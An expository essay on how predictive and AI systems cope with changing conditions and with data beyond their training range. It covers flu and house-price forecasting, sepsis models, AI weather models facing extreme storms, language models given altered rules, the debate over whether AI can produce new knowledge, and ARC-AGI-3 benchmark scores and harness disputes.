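*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes the errors at least partly to these changes, and also to the engineers' decision not to use earlier official reports. The formula was also fragile from the start. The engineers had chosen its search terms by how well they matched only 1,152 data points, and had to remove some about high-school basketball, whose season happens to coincide with flu season.

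The errors in Google's flu estimates were quite easy to see, because one week's error helped to predict the next and official figures arrived about two weeks later. Over the test period, Google's estimates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, and forecasts from past official figures were off by 0.31. A formula that combined both and adjusted for recent errors was off by 0.23. The searches still contained useful information about flu, and regular correction would have recovered it.

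Zillow, an American property website, lost much more money. It used to buy homes, renovate them and resell them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said this relied on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). That November, it cut the value of its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). It closed the home-buying business and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

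Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had misread the frothy pandemic market. Both accounts fit a shift in conditions, but there are other possible causes. Zillow couldn't renovate and resell homes as fast as it had planned, so it held them for longer. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high, which would have cost Zillow money even in a calm market. Its published results don't separate these causes, or show whether experienced human buyers would have done any better. The mistake was so expensive because Zillow was buying more than 100 homes a day, and could buy thousands before the first sales showed that it was overpaying.

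### Measuring the damage

Many things go wrong at once in deployed systems, so researchers also build tests in which they control what changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* isolates the effect of time on a sepsis model for intensive care. Researchers trained the model on patients admitted between 2008 and 2010, then tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Its performance declined noticeably but was far from collapsing. Out of 100 patients, 11 of them septic, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier group.

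Changes of place can do more harm. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets published in 2021, includes a task in which models look for tumours in tissue images. A standard model was right about 93% of the time on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and about 70% of the time on images from a new hospital, where the tissue staining looked different. Wild-Time, a collection from 2022, follows five tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, over several years. On average, models performed 20% worse on data from after the training period. In both projects, training methods designed to resist shift did not consistently outperform ordinary training.

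When the data changes, models' rankings are more stable than their scores. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models on several image tasks and found that those with higher accuracy on familiar images were usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. The relationship was nearly a straight line once they had rescaled the axes. The pattern was weaker for some shifts, including the one between hospitals in the tumour images.

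People handled at least one mild shift better than the models of the time. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) asked five trained people to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, and from a newer set that other researchers had gathered by the same procedure. The people were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one.

Large pretrained models narrowed this gap. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, it matched an older network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same objects, the older network's accuracy fell to 25%, while CLIP's was 60%. Later experiments traced most of this advantage to the variety of CLIP's training pictures. If the training data already includes thousands of sketches, another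 sketch isn't really a shift in distribution, so broad training works partly by covering more conditions in advance.

The same should help a language model that moves from one hospital's notes to another's, or from legal prose to chat. It helps less with changes over time, because the training text stops on a certain date. A harness can give the model this week's prices or regulations. That corrects outdated facts, but it may not correct general expectations the model has absorbed from decades of older text, such as what a normal interest rate is.

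### Shifts that an agent can meet

More can change around an agent, because it acts as well as predicts. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort these changes for agents that learn by trial and error. They break one step of an agent's work into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

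For a warehouse robot, s is the state of the warehouse, o is what the camera shows, a is the robot's action, s′ is the state that follows and r is the reward. Each factor can change separately. The robot may start in a different aisle, someone may knock its camera, its software may move to a cheaper chip that rounds numbers more coarsely, the floor may become slippery, or the owner may start to reward speed over care. These changes can happen between training and use, or while the robot is working.

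An environment shifts when the rules governing it change, so it can be stable even if things in it move. For example, if obstacles move one square at every step under a fixed rule, an agent can learn that rule. The environment would shift if the obstacles began moving two squares at a time.

An agent that handles one of these changes may fail completely under another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robot hand. The table shows the percentage success rates of two training methods that learn from camera images. The figures for the original scene are estimates from published graphs.

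| Method | Original scene | Very different colours | Very different moving background | Very different camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 60 | 56 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 32 | 32 | 51 |

A buyer who tested only with new colours would choose PIE-G, which performs poorly when the camera moves. In a driving simulator, a third method, SVEA, scored about 90 in training and 98 in mildly different weather, but 3.3 on roads with an unfamiliar layout.

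Wibowo and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents could keep learning after conditions changed. Agents using three standard learning methods had to find a goal on a 30-by-30 grid. After 250 attempts, the experimenters changed one factor and gave the agents 150 more attempts to recover. When fixed obstacles began to move, the agent using a method called DQN returned almost to its earlier success rate, while the one using PPO recovered very little. When the experimenters shifted the agent's view by one square, DQN's performance dropped sharply, while PPO's barely fell. All three methods performed worse after every kind of change than they did without one.

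These small programs start from scratch, and agents built on language models may react differently. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust any general claim that a system is robust or fragile under changing conditions.

### Noticing drift and correcting it

The quickest way to monitor a model is to check its inputs and outputs, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. A hospital can train a second model to distinguish this month's charts from last year's, as in the estimate of D, or count alerts. But these checks can raise false alarms and miss real shifts. A new brand of thermometer may make the charts easy to tell apart without affecting the model's scores. Wibowo and colleagues describe a shift that such checks could miss. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts there only 30% of the time, but its camera has also been mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70%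 of the time. The agent may detect the change only when it moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

Outcomes are better evidence, and the more often they arrive, the sooner they reveal a problem. The University of Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months that Wong and colleagues studied, or about 11 a day. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a week of cases is enough to estimate the share that a model catches to within 15 percentage points, and a little over nine weeks is enough to estimate it to within 5.

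Drift makes this harder, because old outcomes stop being relevant while the hospital is still collecting new ones. Suppose the share of cases caught falls by one point a week. An average over the past six weeks is then about 3 points out of date, and sampling error adds about 6 more. A shorter period would make the estimate more current but noisier, and a longer one would do the reverse, so the hospital can't get the total error much below 9 points. With ten times as many patients, it could use three weeks of data and reduce the error to about 4 points. The size of the error therefore depends on how fast performance drifts relative to how fast outcomes come in.

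Even with many outcomes, a single average can hide a decline in performance. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) give the example of three agents with the same average score, one of which starts best and ends worst. They recommend plotting performance over time.

Once the hospital knows about the drift, it can retrain the model, which requires recent cases with known outcomes. It then has to decide how much weight to give them. If α is the weight on new cases, training minimises

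α · (error on new cases) + (1 − α) · (error on old cases).

Setting α to 1 trains the model only on new cases, which are relevant but few, while setting it to 0 trains the model only on old cases, which are plentiful but may be out of date. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the best value depends on the distance between old and new conditions and on the number of cases from each. In their tests on product reviews, values in between did better than using only old cases, using only new ones, or counting every case equally.

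Other methods are meant to adapt a model before any new outcomes are known, for instance by giving more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones. This can work for covariate shift, but not when the relation between readings and sepsis has changed, and in that case reweighting sometimes makes the errors much larger. In the intensive-care study, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, one such method used data from 1,500 recent patients without their outcomes. The resulting model missed about as many cases as one trained in the ordinary way on data up to 2016.

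*Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) describes two further options for robot designers. They can vary a simulator's lighting, textures and physics during training so that the real world looks like one more variation, although this covers only the variations that somebody thought of. They can also let the robot hand control to a person. One self-driving system records how well it has detected pedestrians at each location and gives up control where its record is poor. This works only if a person is available and does better in those places.

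People also noticed the problem with the sepsis model at Michigan in 2020. The nurses knew that a pandemic had begun, which the model could not take into account, and the hospital paused the alerts within four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. This is some evidence that people handle sudden change better, though only in noticing that a tool has become unhelpful. Nobody measured whether the nurses' own judgment of sepsis held up better than the model's.

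Conditions often drift in routine work, although people commonly treat it as stable. Sepsis cases, flu seasons and spam all recur, and all of them change over time. Repetition provides a steady supply of outcomes, so anyone monitoring them can catch the drift while most of the decisions are still to come. Zillow had the repetition, but it made decisions faster than it received results. The manufacturer with one new factory is in a worse position. If the market has moved away from the forecast, the most direct evidence will be the factory's own sales, which arrive only after the money has been spent.

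## Predicting outside the range of past data

A hospital can correct a sepsis model for patients in their nineties if it has treated some of them. If the oldest patient in its data was 85, the model's estimate for a 95-year-old depends on how its formula continues past 85, and the hospital can't tell from past cases alone how it should continue.

Suppose we know a curve at three points: y is 1 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The formula y = x² fits these points, but so does y = x² + x³ − x. At x = 3 the first formula gives 9 and the second gives 33. More points between −1 and 1 would rule out the second formula, but they could never rule out every alternative, because a curve can match x² exactly up to x = 1 and take any values beyond it.

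### How a network continues a curve

Which of these continuations a neural network produces depends on how it is built. Many networks consist of units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, and then rise in a straight line. Their sum is a line made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on. A network trained on y = x² between −1 and 1 can follow the curve closely with many short pieces. Beyond 1 there is no data to train further bends, so the network tends to continue in a straight line. If it follows the tangent at x = 1, which is y = 2x − 1, it gives 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. The error is (x − 1)², which grows from 0.01 at x = 1.1 to 81 at x = 10.

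A car's braking distance also grows roughly with the square of its speed. Suppose a car needs 15 metres to brake from 50 km/h, and a network has trained only on speeds up to 50 km/h. By the same reasoning, the network would predict 75 metres from 150 km/h, but the car would need about 135.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a general version of this. Let f be the network's output, v any direction away from the origin, t the distance travelled in that direction and h a further step. Then

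f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β · h as t grows,

where β is a constant for that direction. In other words, the output approaches a straight line, and the remaining discrepancy in its slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and train in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly straight soon after leaving the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

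The networks did extrapolate well when the true relation was a straight line and the training data covered every direction. Errors were much larger if one input was always positive or never varied in the training data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Because the collection leaves out some combinations of animal and background, a network may learn the wrong relation between them.

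The remedy for curved relations is to build the curved part into the network or its inputs, so that only a straight-line relation is left to learn. A network that receives x² as an input, for example, can get from there to 9 with a straight line. Finding the shortest route across a road map is a more useful case. The distance d(u) from the start to a town u is

d(u) = min over neighbouring towns v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

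where w is the length of the road between them. Taking the minimum is non-linear, but adding two lengths is linear. If the network's design already takes the minimum, training has to teach it only the addition, and it can then handle bigger maps and longer roads than those it trained on.

The designer has to know the right structure or search for it, and ordinary tests may not reveal whether it is missing, because a flexible network can imitate the minimum well enough inside the training range without having it built in. People also need the right structure to predict beyond their data. An engineer who knows the physics of braking will get 135 metres, while someone with only a table of low-speed tests might well draw a straight line too.

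### A weather model without strong storms

Weather forecasting is a good place to study extrapolation because some of its models have the physics built in. These physics-based models calculate how air moves using equations that hold for record temperatures as well as ordinary ones. AI weather models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physical model.

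In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model called FourCastNet without the strongest tropical cyclones. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), about 25% of the data. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, and this threshold corresponds roughly to storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. For comparison, the researchers trained one version on all the data and another with an equally large random part removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

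They then tested the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Both versions whose training data included strong storms predicted this intensification, though about a day late, and nearly all of their 255 forecasts went below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and its forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

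Results for the whole set of storms were similar. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the altered training data, the model predicted that it would weaken towards strengths found in that data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

This failure would be hard to notice in advance, because the altered model forecast everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other models did. An emergency planner would have received a plausible but wrong forecast of a moderate storm.

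The altered data still contained pressures below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing water. Training on strong tropical cyclones from other oceans did help. Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those of the version trained on all the data.

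*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of Dubai's floods of April 2024, suggests that newer models also learn from similar storms in other regions. The area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but forecast less than 33 mm. The researchers found many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, elsewhere in the northern hemisphere's training data. They concluded that GraphCast and AIFS had learned from those storms, which they call *translocation*, and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. Retraining either model without the distant storms would have taken too much computing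 power, so this evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment.

They also distinguish two kinds of *gray swan*, a physically possible event missing from the historical record. A regional gray swan is new to one place but has a similar, equally strong precedent elsewhere. A global gray swan has no such precedent anywhere.

A newer result is a partial exception to the cyclone finding. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, built a model that takes the first hours of a storm in southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and had the model continue them. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak,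 and this share did not fall steadily as storms became more severe. However, the researchers had instructed the model to generate an extreme storm. The test therefore showed that the model could produce plausible storms beyond its data, but did not test whether it could recognise that one was coming, which a forecaster also has to do.

### Do physics-based models do better on records?

The cyclone experiment did not include a physics-based model, but Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on average, but HRES was better at almost every lead time for temperatures and winds that broke local records. The AI models underestimated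 record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature exceeded the old record. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that reading. The AI models in the comparison each gave a single number, and their training rewarded them for forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 44°C, the best forecast of the average is 41°C, which is 3 degrees too low whenever a 44°C record occurs. Even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low when scored only on record days, and the shortfall grows as the selected days get more extreme. HRES gives one physically possible outcome instead of an average, so the two kinds of forecast aren't directly comparable.

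A fairer test uses *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the AI ensembles, the share was 9% to 21%. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and the AI ensembles still had better overall scores.

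*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. Two days ahead, their errors for heat records were 18% to 34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, on a score that counts both missed records and false alarms. Their advantage was larger for heat far beyond the old records, but much of it came from fewer false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, and in those cases three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one. The AI ensembles did better on extreme cold that actually occurred, while results for wind were mixed. Checking the forecasts against a different dataset also changed some rankings.

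Even the single-number AI models may have captured more about extremes than their raw forecasts showed. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that these models were potentially more accurate than physics-based models on record-breaking events after both received the same statistical adjustment.

These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record local temperature may resemble conditions elsewhere in the model's global training data. Translocation would therefore let the models forecast local records well, but their success doesn't show how they would handle an event with no precedent anywhere.

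The new AI ensembles predict cyclones' positions better than their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one of them, FGN, located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble. But FGN underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately. Training on more suitable data seems to improve forecasts of strength. WeatherNext Cyclones, an AI system also trained on a special database of past cyclones, has run live since June 2025, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it forecasts intensity better than specialised physics-based models. This shows skill at forecasting real cyclones, but it doesn't test extrapolation, because nobody withheld the strong storms from the system's training.

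All these comparisons are between computer programs. Physics-based models contain much human knowledge, but none of the studies measured how well human forecasters predict unprecedented weather using their own judgment.

### Language models and altered rules

The unfamiliar cases a language model faces more often involve a new rule than a larger number. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models of the time familiar tasks with one rule changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. They also checked whether the models understood the new rule. The models did much worse under the changed rules, though usually better than random guessing. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes 11 such tasks and interprets the results as a sign that the models have some abstract ability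 but also rely on narrow procedures that transfer poorly.

Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so a drop in accuracy shows that practice matters, but it doesn't show that models have less abstract ability than people. The models in this test are several generations old, and newer ones usually write out their working before answering.

The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a *chain of thought*. Zhao, Tan and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that this reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from the training data and fails outside them. They trained models from scratch on puzzles built from two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. In the main tests, each puzzle applied two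 operations in a row, and the model had to write both the intermediate result and the answer.

The models solved every puzzle that used a familiar combination. When the researchers trained a model on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, it solved 0.01% of the puzzles. It always got the intermediate result right but almost always got the final answer wrong. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on five-letter ones, sometimes by giving a four-letter answer.

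These models had between 62,000 and 3 billion *parameters*, the adjustable weights in a network, while some current language models have about a trillion. They were also trained only on the puzzles, whereas a person given the fourth combination already understands from everyday life what it means to do something twice. In another test, the models were trained only on moving letters along the alphabet, then had to move the first letter to the end. The symbol for that operation was not in their training data, so no learner could have known what it meant, and their score of 0% is little evidence about reasoning.

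Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error on new puzzles. Like Ben-David and colleagues' limit for changed conditions, it grows with the distance between the old and new distributions. If the new puzzles never occur in training, the limit is at least twice the largest possible error. It is then consistent with anything from complete failure to perfect performance, so only the experiments can support the claim of a mirage.

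Some of those experiments used larger models that had already trained on ordinary text. After further training on the puzzles, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved 8.5% of puzzles with the missing combination, and Qwen3 with 14 billion solved 0.01%. When the further training included only puzzles with two operations, the models solved almost none with three. So size and earlier training on ordinary text don't protect a model from this failure. However, each model had gone through about three million training examples, counting repeats, which could easily teach it that every answer takes exactly two steps. The results are therefore a good reason to be careful about narrow retraining, but weaker evidence about how a general-purpose model handles a new rule that its user explains in plain words.

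The failure was also easy to repair, since a model quickly learned the new combination once it made up roughly 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. They also cite research in which writing out steps partly improved performance on unfamiliar problems, and in which language models generalised reliably when old and new tasks shared an underlying structure. Sun and colleagues' weather models behaved similarly. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean helped them predict strong cyclones in another, but training on storms with a different mechanism did not.

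### What counts as outside the data

Zhao and colleagues created all the training data for their small models, so they knew exactly what it did not contain. Outsiders can't check this for most large models, because developers rarely publish the training text, and even a full copy would be hard to search for every reworded version of a problem. A correct answer may therefore be memorized, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the problem was new to the model. Puzzles invented after a model's training, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, reduce this difficulty, but they may still resemble older games.

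Even with the data, it can be unclear whether a new case falls outside the range of past data, because "outside" has no single meaning when a case has many features. Suppose a bank has 199 old loans and records 100 unrelated measurements for each. A new loan has a 1% chance of falling outside the range of the old ones on any one measurement, and a 63% chance of doing so on at least one of the 100. If being outside on one measurement were enough, most ordinary loans would count as extrapolation. A case can also have every feature in range but in a new combination. In Dubai, the humidity and the northward wind were each within the range of local records, but together they carried more moisture north than ever before.

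Whether text falls outside the range of past data also depends on the level of description, since almost every sentence a model writes is new but very few of the concepts are. Few documents contain many sums in base 9, but plenty explain how base 9 works. When a model proves a new theorem, the proof is absent from its training text, but the definitions and many of the techniques are probably there.

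It is often more useful to ask which relation has to carry over from the known cases, and whether it still holds. The manufacturer's product may be new to the company but still be a regional gray swan, if other firms have entered markets that worked the same way and people have written about them. A language model could then draw on those accounts, as GraphCast seems to have drawn on distant storms. But someone has to judge whether those markets really worked the same way, because a precedent can look relevant and turn out not to be, as low pressure outside the tropics did.

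## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A person without a useful precedent can still work out the rules by trying something and watching what happens. Some management scholars argue that AI can't do this, because everything it produces comes from past data. If they are right, AI is unsuited to new situations even when conditions are stable and feedback is quick.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

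*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins by comparing how language models and children learn language. A language model of early 2024 was trained on about 13 trillion words and word fragments, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read. A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years and still says things it has never heard. Felin and Holweg conclude that children must do more than collect statistics. They argue that a language model does little more than learn which words and ideas tend to occur together. In their view, it can restate what people have written in endless new ways, but its only guide to whether something is true is how often people have written it.

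In one thought experiment, a language model is trained in 1633 on every text that existed at the time. Nearly all the astronomy in those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would call Galileo deluded. It would rate Tycho Brahe's astrology more favourably, because Brahe was an eminent astronomer and his writings on the subject were popular. Both men held beliefs that went beyond the evidence, and the model could not tell which of them was right.

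On the usual account, a rational person believes something only as strongly as the evidence supports it. Felin and Holweg call this data-belief symmetry, and they argue that new knowledge depends on *data-belief asymmetry*. Someone has to hold a belief before the evidence supports it, and keep it long enough to find that evidence.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died in an attempt in 1896, and in 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience. The New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. According to Felin and Holweg, no rational Bayesian should have believed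 in flight at that point, yet the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. Felin and Holweg argue that the Wrights succeeded because they had a causal theory, which divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. The theory let them decide which experiments to run and which data to ignore, including the weight of birds. A model has no such theory, Felin and Holweg conclude, so it can produce real novelty only by fluke.

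Felin and Holweg admit that they picked an example whose ending they knew. Many people have believed just as firmly in perpetual motion machines, so defying the evidence can't explain why the Wright brothers were right. People can also test an idea without believing in it. If an experiment costs one dollar and success would be worth $500, it is worth running at any chance of success above 1 in 500. LeConte's reasoning was also poor by Bayesian standards, since he extrapolated from muscle-powered animals to machines with engines. The argument therefore rests on the causal theory, and on whether a model can form and test one.

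An early reply, *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024), makes two objections. The first is that a model's apparent beliefs depend on its instructions. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from that year, denied that a table is conscious, but when told to answer as a creative scientist, it speculated about how a table might be conscious. This shows that models can voice unorthodox ideas, but the harder part is judging which ones are right. The hypothetical model of 1633 could have defended both Galileo and Brahe's astrology on request.

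The second objection is better. An experiment is a sequence of actions, much as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that can learn to predict suitable words might also learn to choose suitable experiments. The review accepts that a model that can't act on its surroundings can't discover anything new about them. On this view, the limit applies to chatbots that only answer questions but might not apply to agents. Felin and Holweg leave some room for this too. In a footnote, they limit their claims to AI up to 2024 and allow that later systems might reproduce human reasoning.

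### The argument from frequency

*Mean Articulation Machines* (2026), which appeared in the same journal, argues that current language models cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs, for a related reason. A model learns to give higher probabilities to ideas that occur more often in its training text. When it writes, software picks each word from the most likely candidates, so rare combinations seldom appear. The paper ranks a strategist's tasks by how difficult this makes them for a model. Summarising documents and applying standard business frameworks are easy, while analogies and simple business ideas are slightly harder. Models do worse at forming hypotheses and at deduction, where they are roughly 20% to 30% behind people on most tests by the paper's estimate. Breakthroughs are the hardest.

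In experiments that McCoy and colleagues published in 2023, models could handle a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is common online, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places. All three ciphers follow the same rule, so a system that understood it would have managed them all. The models also gave the right birthday for very famous people 99% of the time and for obscure people about 23% of the time, though obscure birthdays are hard for anyone.

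Frequency clearly affected how accurate those models were, but that doesn't mean a model can produce only frequent ideas. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word proof, and each word it picks had a 50% chance. Each choice is ordinary, but the chance of that exact text is 1 in 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, so almost certainly nobody has written it before. Felin and Holweg would answer, fairly, that new wording isn't a new idea. But people also reach new ideas through long series of fairly ordinary steps, and only a test can show whether a model's steps lead to new ideas. The frequency argument also describes training on text better than it describes the trial-and-error training that now follows, which rewards a model for answers that work, whether or not they are common.

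### Games without instructions

Felin and Holweg themselves mention a suitable test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet created these puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems absent from its training data. The third version requires players to experiment, so it more closely matches the argument about flight. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 private games and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

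Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to solve by luck, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. To check that luck wasn't enough to solve the later levels, the designers ran a program that made random moves, and required each of those levels to remain unsolved after a million moves.

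The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can rely only on basic expectations, such as that objects persist and bump into each other. They also wanted each game to differ from the rest, so they compared the lengths of programs that could solve the games, an approach that resembles Kolmogorov complexity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

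Scores depend on the number of actions, because a player who has understood a game needs fewer of them. For each level that the AI completes on its first encounter with the game, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level, also on a first encounter. The foundation caps S slightly above 1. If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100 it scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for a game with n levels is therefore

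E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

with zero for any level the AI didn't complete. A second cap stops an AI from making up for missing levels by being very efficient on the others. The final score is the average over all games. An AI that completed every level with three times as many actions as people would score only 11%, so a low score can hide a good deal of partial success. Reasoning between moves costs nothing.

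When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. It excluded games that fewer than two people completed. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical participant would fail some games. The number h leaves out everyone who gave up on the level, so an AI that scores 100% has matched the people who succeeded, which is a higher standard than matching the average participant.

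When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, which seemed to strongly support Felin and Holweg. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%.

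### What the harness changes

The lower figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which discards the model's chain of thought after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote down. If the model worked out why a key had no effect but didn't record the conclusion, it has to work it out again, perhaps by pressing the key a second time. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

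Forgetting lowers scores sharply under this system, because a model that needs twice as many actions loses three quarters of the points for a level. Forgetting also costs money. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000, compared with about $19,000 for its 99.9% run. The gap is similar for other recent models. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in Faisal's (2026) report on the foundation's December results, in *ARC Prize 2026*.

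| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

There has been a dispute since July over which column counts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official test had switched off retained reasoning and the condensing of long records, two features available to OpenAI's ordinary customers. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these features on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new overall score of 38.3%. A tripling to 38.3% implies a starting point near 13%, not the official 7.78%, so OpenAI's runs probably differed from the official ones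 in more than these two settings.

Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are off limits, but general settings open to every customer are fair. The foundation had good reason to worry about such harnesses, because they can contain strategies that people worked out and that may not carry over to the next game. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

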